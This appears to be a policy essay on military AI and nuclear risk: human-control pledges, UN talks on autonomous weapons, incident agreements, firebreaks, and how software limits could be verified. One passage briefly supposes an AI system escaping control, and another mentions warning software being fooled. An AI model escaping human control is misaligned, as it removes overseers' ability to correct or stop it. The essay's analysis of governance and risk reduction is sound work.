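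Aguirre points out that autonomous weapons and advanced AI both encourage an arms race, involve governments and secrecy, and may behave in ways their owners cannot predict. Early versions of both are dangerous because they make mistakes, and later ones because they work so well. International bodies that discuss AI often leave out military uses to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the hardest issue. He thought autonomous weapons were the best place to start because AI researchers strongly opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few companies were profiting from them.

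The critic doubted that this mattered much, and was unsure whether people had learned anything useful for AGI from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Aguirre replied that the treaty banning biological weapons was a better comparison. The critic also argued that a ban would give up a chance to learn how to build military AI safely, and that AGI needs responsible development, not a ban. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so armed forces could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems.

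The critic predicted that autonomous weapons might look like an easy subject for agreement in 2020 but would become a harder one as they became useful in battle. Events have since supported this. AI-guided drones have spread widely in Ukraine, so governments at war now have strong reasons to refuse limits, and manufacturers have sales to protect.

The two technologies also differ in how easily inspectors could check them. An autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software, which is easy to hide. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing power in large buildings, which are harder to hide. Governments that failed to control autonomous weapons might therefore still be able to control advanced AI. But success with autonomous weapons would not give them a ready-made way to inspect data centres.

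By working together to reduce the risks from autonomous drones, officials from rival armed forces would learn to exchange information about accidents, agree on what human control means and explain a malfunction before the other side retaliated. They would need these skills if an AI system escaped control or if one country suspected another of preparing to win an AI race. But they would also learn them by working on AI in nuclear command systems, where nuclear experts already expect an agreement to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

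## What would lower the risk, and what has been agreed?

Governments have agreed on very little that would stop a drone from setting off a nuclear crisis. Their clearest promises are to have humans make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which few leaders had wanted to leave to a machine. The table lists the main proposals and the dangers each would reduce.

| Measure | Danger it would reduce | Could a rival check it? | Position in December 2026 |
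|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | A machine orders an attack | Hardly | Statements by several states, no treaty |
| Ban on nuclear-armed drones | A lost link or false signal leads to a nuclear explosion | Partly | No agreement |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Software starts or widens a war | Hardly | UN talks until 2028 |
| Incidents agreement and hotlines | A rival mistakes an accident for an attack | There is little to check | US–China channel agreed in September 2026 |
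| No attacks on warning radars or command sites | A raid blinds a nuclear power | Yes, from the damage | A narrow version between India and Pakistan |
| Separate nuclear and conventional forces | A conventional raid destroys nuclear weapons | Partly | No general agreement |
| Shelters, dispersal and lower alert | Leaders fear for their weapons or act in haste | Partly, but a state can act without a check | Each state decides alone |

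### Promises to keep a human in charge

Britain, France and the United States promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that the 2022 American nuclear policy review used similar words, keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. Because the wording includes "informing", the promise also covers warnings and advice. But it only requires a person to take part, so software could still choose which warnings that person sees.

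In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on narrower wording, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That wording would still allow a leader to have only three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, describes the agreement as only a starting point.

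Votes at the United Nations show less agreement than these statements suggest. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Three of the six had made the 2022 promise. Their votes did not strictly contradict it, because the promise concerned decisions and the resolution covers whole command systems. But they were evidently unwilling to let other states decide the terms of human control.

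Support for a milder text on military AI in general has also fallen among the big powers. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee in 2024. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against its successor.

India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human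 control* (2026).

The newest promise, which may also be the broadest, came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and the Chinese one, which mentions only keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which actions count as major. A drone attack on a warning radar, for example, could count as major because of its possible consequences, even if the explosion was small.

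No earlier promise would have applied to the drone attacks on Russia's bombers and radars, because the drones carried ordinary explosives. The promises also barely cover decision-support systems. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations, accept independent audits, and discuss automated "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

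A firebreak might let warning software pass a report upwards but make it physically unable to raise the alert level or send an order. The software could not then act alone, but an officer could still trust a wrong report. To guard against that, a rule would need to be more specific than "human control". It could require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before software labels an attack as confirmed. Stanislav Petrov applied a similar test in 1983. Armed forces will resist reporting such rules in detail, because a description of how warning software works would also help someone trying to fool it.

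### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Rules on autonomous weapons could cover the conventional drones that promises about nuclear weapons leave out. The main talks on such rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, but the effort failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. News' *UN sees progress on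 autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

The experts now have a mandate to turn elements of a possible instrument into a text. They had already reached consensus on those elements before the conference, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The Red Cross still called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had voted in a UN committee in October for negotiating an instrument. Some observers would move the talks to a forum where no single state has a veto, but the states that now block binding rules could refuse to sign the result.

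The talks are mainly about protecting people from unlawful attacks, and their proposals only partly address the nuclear danger. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that hunts bombers, radars or missile trucks targets machines, so the ban on targeting people would not cover it. Restrictions could still help if they limited how long and how widely a weapon may search. For example, a limit of one hour and ten square kilometres would let a drone finish an attack on a tank after jamming had cut its link to its operator, but would make it useless for hunting mobile missiles across a country.

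### What American policy allows

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires special reviews of autonomous weapons to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means is a more basic gap.

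American policy moved towards more autonomy in 2026. In April, the Pentagon approved an unpublished targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine also states that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

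In June Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. It also withdrew Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Even if officials keep the ban in another form, the withdrawal shows that a presidential memorandum does little to bind the next president.

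By early December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make testing more consistent and give rivals someone to call after an accident, but it will also have an interest in making weapons more autonomous.

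### Nuclear-armed drones and the lapsed treaties

A ban on nuclear-armed drones would remove the danger that a lost link or a false signal sets off a warhead on a vehicle with nobody on board. It is hard to define these drones without including ordinary missiles, which have no crews either. The ban could cover any crewless vehicle that can carry a nuclear weapon on patrol before anyone has ordered an attack. That would rule out nuclear patrols by a B-21 bomber without pilots and a Poseidon that waits at sea, but not a Poseidon that travels straight to a chosen target.

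Horowitz expects most countries to avoid such weapons anyway, because they would not want to lose control of them, but grants that Russia is a large exception. Most states could therefore accept the ban easily, but it would achieve little without Russia. Putin has justified Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, so Russia would probably ask for limits on those defences in return, and the United States is currently expanding them.

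Inspectors could verify compliance with part of such a ban. The Poseidon torpedo needs specially built or converted submarines, which satellites can photograph in port. Compliance would be harder to verify for the B-21 bomber, because having a cockpit does not prove that it will fly with a crew.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which binds Russia and the United States, forbids placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. But American negotiators said at the time that it did not apply to vessels resting on the bottom, and Russia could argue that a Poseidon is such a vessel.

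New START had a procedure for discussing new kinds of strategic weapons, so it would have been a natural place to raise the problem. It expired in February 2026, and Trump did not respond to a Russian offer to keep its limits for another year, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). For the first time since 1972, no binding limits apply to the largest arsenals, as the president of the General Assembly noted in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). A state that fears that drones threaten its missiles can now build as many more missiles as it likes, and its rival has to guess how many.

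The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre that Horowitz directs. The paper argues that AI may now be an easier subject for nuclear powers to discuss than warhead numbers, because governments are already worried about AI and China refuses to discuss its nuclear build-up.

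The one opening since then came in Shenzhen, where Trump, Xi and Putin declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration sets no deadline or format, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a modest start, with each side explaining which of the other's new weapons it fears and how they might lead to escalation. For instance, if China said which drones it thought could find its missile trucks, the United States would learn where its own deployments might cause panic.

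### Keeping conventional attacks away from nuclear forces

Rivals could agree not to attack each other's warning radars and nuclear command sites, even in a conventional war. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because satellites can photograph a damaged radar, as they did at Armavir in 2024. Commanders could also program drones not to strike the sites' coordinates. This would work for large fixed radars but not for mobile command posts, because no government would tell an enemy where they are.

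The existing agreements are narrow. India and Pakistan's promise not to attack nuclear facilities covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material. It does not mention air bases, so India did not break it by striking Pakistan's Nur Khan air base in 2025. A 1971 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither agreement binds Ukraine, whose drones hit the Russian radars. An understanding that included Ukraine would have to offer it something, and it would want assurance that Russia was not using the protected sites for the conventional war.

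Two researchers in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts have proposed weaker rules. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals, which Brookings published as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a red line against AI attacking those systems on its own. These rules would reduce accidents, but a general could still order the same attack on purpose, and the victim would lose its warning system either way.

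Separating nuclear from conventional forces would also lower the risk. If Russia kept some bombers only for nuclear missions, at their own bases, Ukraine would have no ordinary military reason to hit them. New START provides a precedent for separating forces in a way that a rival can check. Under the treaty, the United States altered some B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine them.

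But separate bases, missiles and communication links are expensive, and some states value the ambiguity because an enemy that cannot tell a conventional DF-26 missile from a nuclear one may hesitate to attack either. Separation can also reveal where the nuclear weapons are. It therefore suits a state whose nuclear forces would survive being recognised, such as one that relies on submarines, much better than a state with a few dozen truck-mounted missiles.

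### Explaining an accident before the other side replies

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks, set common signals and established yearly meetings where naval officers from both sides reviewed complaints. It did not limit the number or type of ships. Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

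Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" on the same pattern, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. It would address the difficulty of proving that a software failure wasn't a deliberate act. Suppose a Chinese drone boat rams an American ship in the South China Sea. Beijing could easily phone to say it was an accident, but the call would prove little. If the agreement also committed China to withdraw every boat running the same software, the Americans could watch whether the boats left.

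A short calculation shows the value of that second step. Say the Americans think an accident and an attack equally likely. If it was an accident, there is a 90% chance that China would withdraw the boats, and if it was an attack, a 20% chance. Once the boats leave, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2),

or 82%. If they stay, it falls to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the agreement could also deepen suspicion, for example when jamming kept a withdrawal order from reaching the boats.

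Horowitz acknowledges that the arrangement would work best in peacetime. States may also refuse to share details that reveal what their systems can do or help a rival fix its own systems. Drones seem more likely to widen a war than to start one, so an agreement that weakens once fighting begins would leave much of the danger unaddressed. It could still help in the tense weeks before a war.

The United States and China took a first step at their September 2026 summit in Washington, where Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CNAS, an American think tank, had argued in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military technology.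 The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has also organised a dialogue in which former American officials and their Chinese counterparts discussed accidental, mistaken and unauthorised nuclear use.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) stresses that these channels have no means of verification or enforcement. They also do not restrain either side's AI. A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Jiang's proposed hotline between the two armed forces would need a rule about who answers and how soon.

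### What a state can do alone

Countries can take some protective steps without an agreement. Shelters with solid roofs and doors would have stopped many of the small drones in Operation Spider's Web, and drones large enough to break through would be harder to smuggle in a truck. Bases can also add guards, jammers and nets, or switch off nearby mobile phone networks when an attack begins. These measures make a raid less tempting without threatening anyone. The main drawback is that shelters hide aircraft from the satellites that rivals use to count them.

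Spreading bombers over more airfields reduces the number that one raid can destroy. But most Russian military airfields have runways too short for heavy bombers, and a sudden dispersal can alarm an enemy. A state can reduce that alarm by dispersing its bombers routinely in peacetime.

Lower alert levels would reduce the danger from false alarms, including any that drones cause, by giving officers more time to recognize them. In the earlier example, the chance that officers still believe the false alarm falls from 8% after 20 minutes to about 0.06% after an hour. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, and Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

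A country with submarines at sea can wait that long, but one that stores its warheads at a few sites away from its missiles might worry that drones would block the roads between the two. Low alert can also cause trouble in a crisis, because the first state to put its warheads back on its missiles looks as if it is about to fire. The safest force is both slow to launch and hard to destroy, so shelters and lower alert levels work better together.

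### How could anyone check software?

Arms control has usually depended on physical evidence. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

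Even a perfect inspection would show only whether a state was complying on the day of the visit. Suppose a state hides six banned warheads among 60 containers. An inspector who opens ten at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one, and a second visit raises that to 90%. But if the banned item is a program, the state can let inspectors check all 60 of its drones and install the program the next morning. More inspections hardly help, because installing it takes only a cable and a few minutes.

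States could limit hardware instead. Inspectors can count drones and check their range, payload and location. A rule that long-range drones must stay a certain distance from a rival's missile bases would work whether a person or software steered them, and remotely piloted drones have done most of the damage so far. But hardware limits are a poor way to control autonomy itself, because piloted drones use the same small computers as autonomous ones for last-mile guidance, which armed forces will not give up.

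Another reply is to check the attack rather than the weapon. Each drone could record who approved the target, and its owner could immediately send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a disputed strike, the owner would release the record and the neutral body would check it against the fingerprint. This would prevent a government from inventing an explanation afterwards, but the government could still write a false record in advance, and a jammed drone could not transmit its record before it exploded. Examining the wreckage is a cruder check that doesn't need the attacker's cooperation. It worked at Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted the drones' computers, but a careful attacker would encrypt them.

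Perry World House argues that rapid changes in AI don't rule out an agreement, because the speed at which armed forces can absorb new technology matters more, and they absorb it slowly. It also points out that much of the technology is commercial, so the methods for testing it are partly public and an agreement could refer to them. Shared tests would help two governments that both wanted reliable weapons, but they would not expose a government that meant to cheat.

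The states would also have to agree on what they were checking. Jiang wants a common definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise both countries could use the term for very different levels of autonomy.

### Would limits bind only the careful side?

If nobody can verify a limit, a government that keeps to it may face a rival that doesn't. The new American targeting doctrine cites rivals' advances as a reason for full autonomy, and Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Fear of a rival that isn't bound by the same limits can also lead countries to leave a treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty after Russia, which had never joined it, invaded Ukraine.

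The objection is stronger for pledges not to automate a nuclear launch. Horowitz warns that states with insecure arsenals, which are the most tempted to automate, may be less willing to sign. The signatories could therefore be mainly the states that were least tempted to automate anyway.

One-sided restraint can be worthwhile because an accident by either side endangers both. If each side's autonomous weapons have a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a crisis, the combined chance is about 4%. If one side adopts stricter rules and cuts its own chance to 0.5%, the total falls to about 2.5%. This reasoning fails if the stricter rules also make that side lose the conventional war, since a nuclear power facing defeat might use its nuclear weapons deliberately.

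How much a state gives up therefore matters more than whether its rival does the same. An army in Ukraine that gave up last-mile guidance might need several times as many drones per target, and no government at war is likely to accept that without proof that its enemy had done the same. A state would give up far less by forbidding its autonomous drones to search near an enemy's nuclear warning radars, because there are few such radars and an attack on one should need a senior commander's approval anyway. The objection does not apply to shelters, which protect the side that builds them whatever its enemy does.
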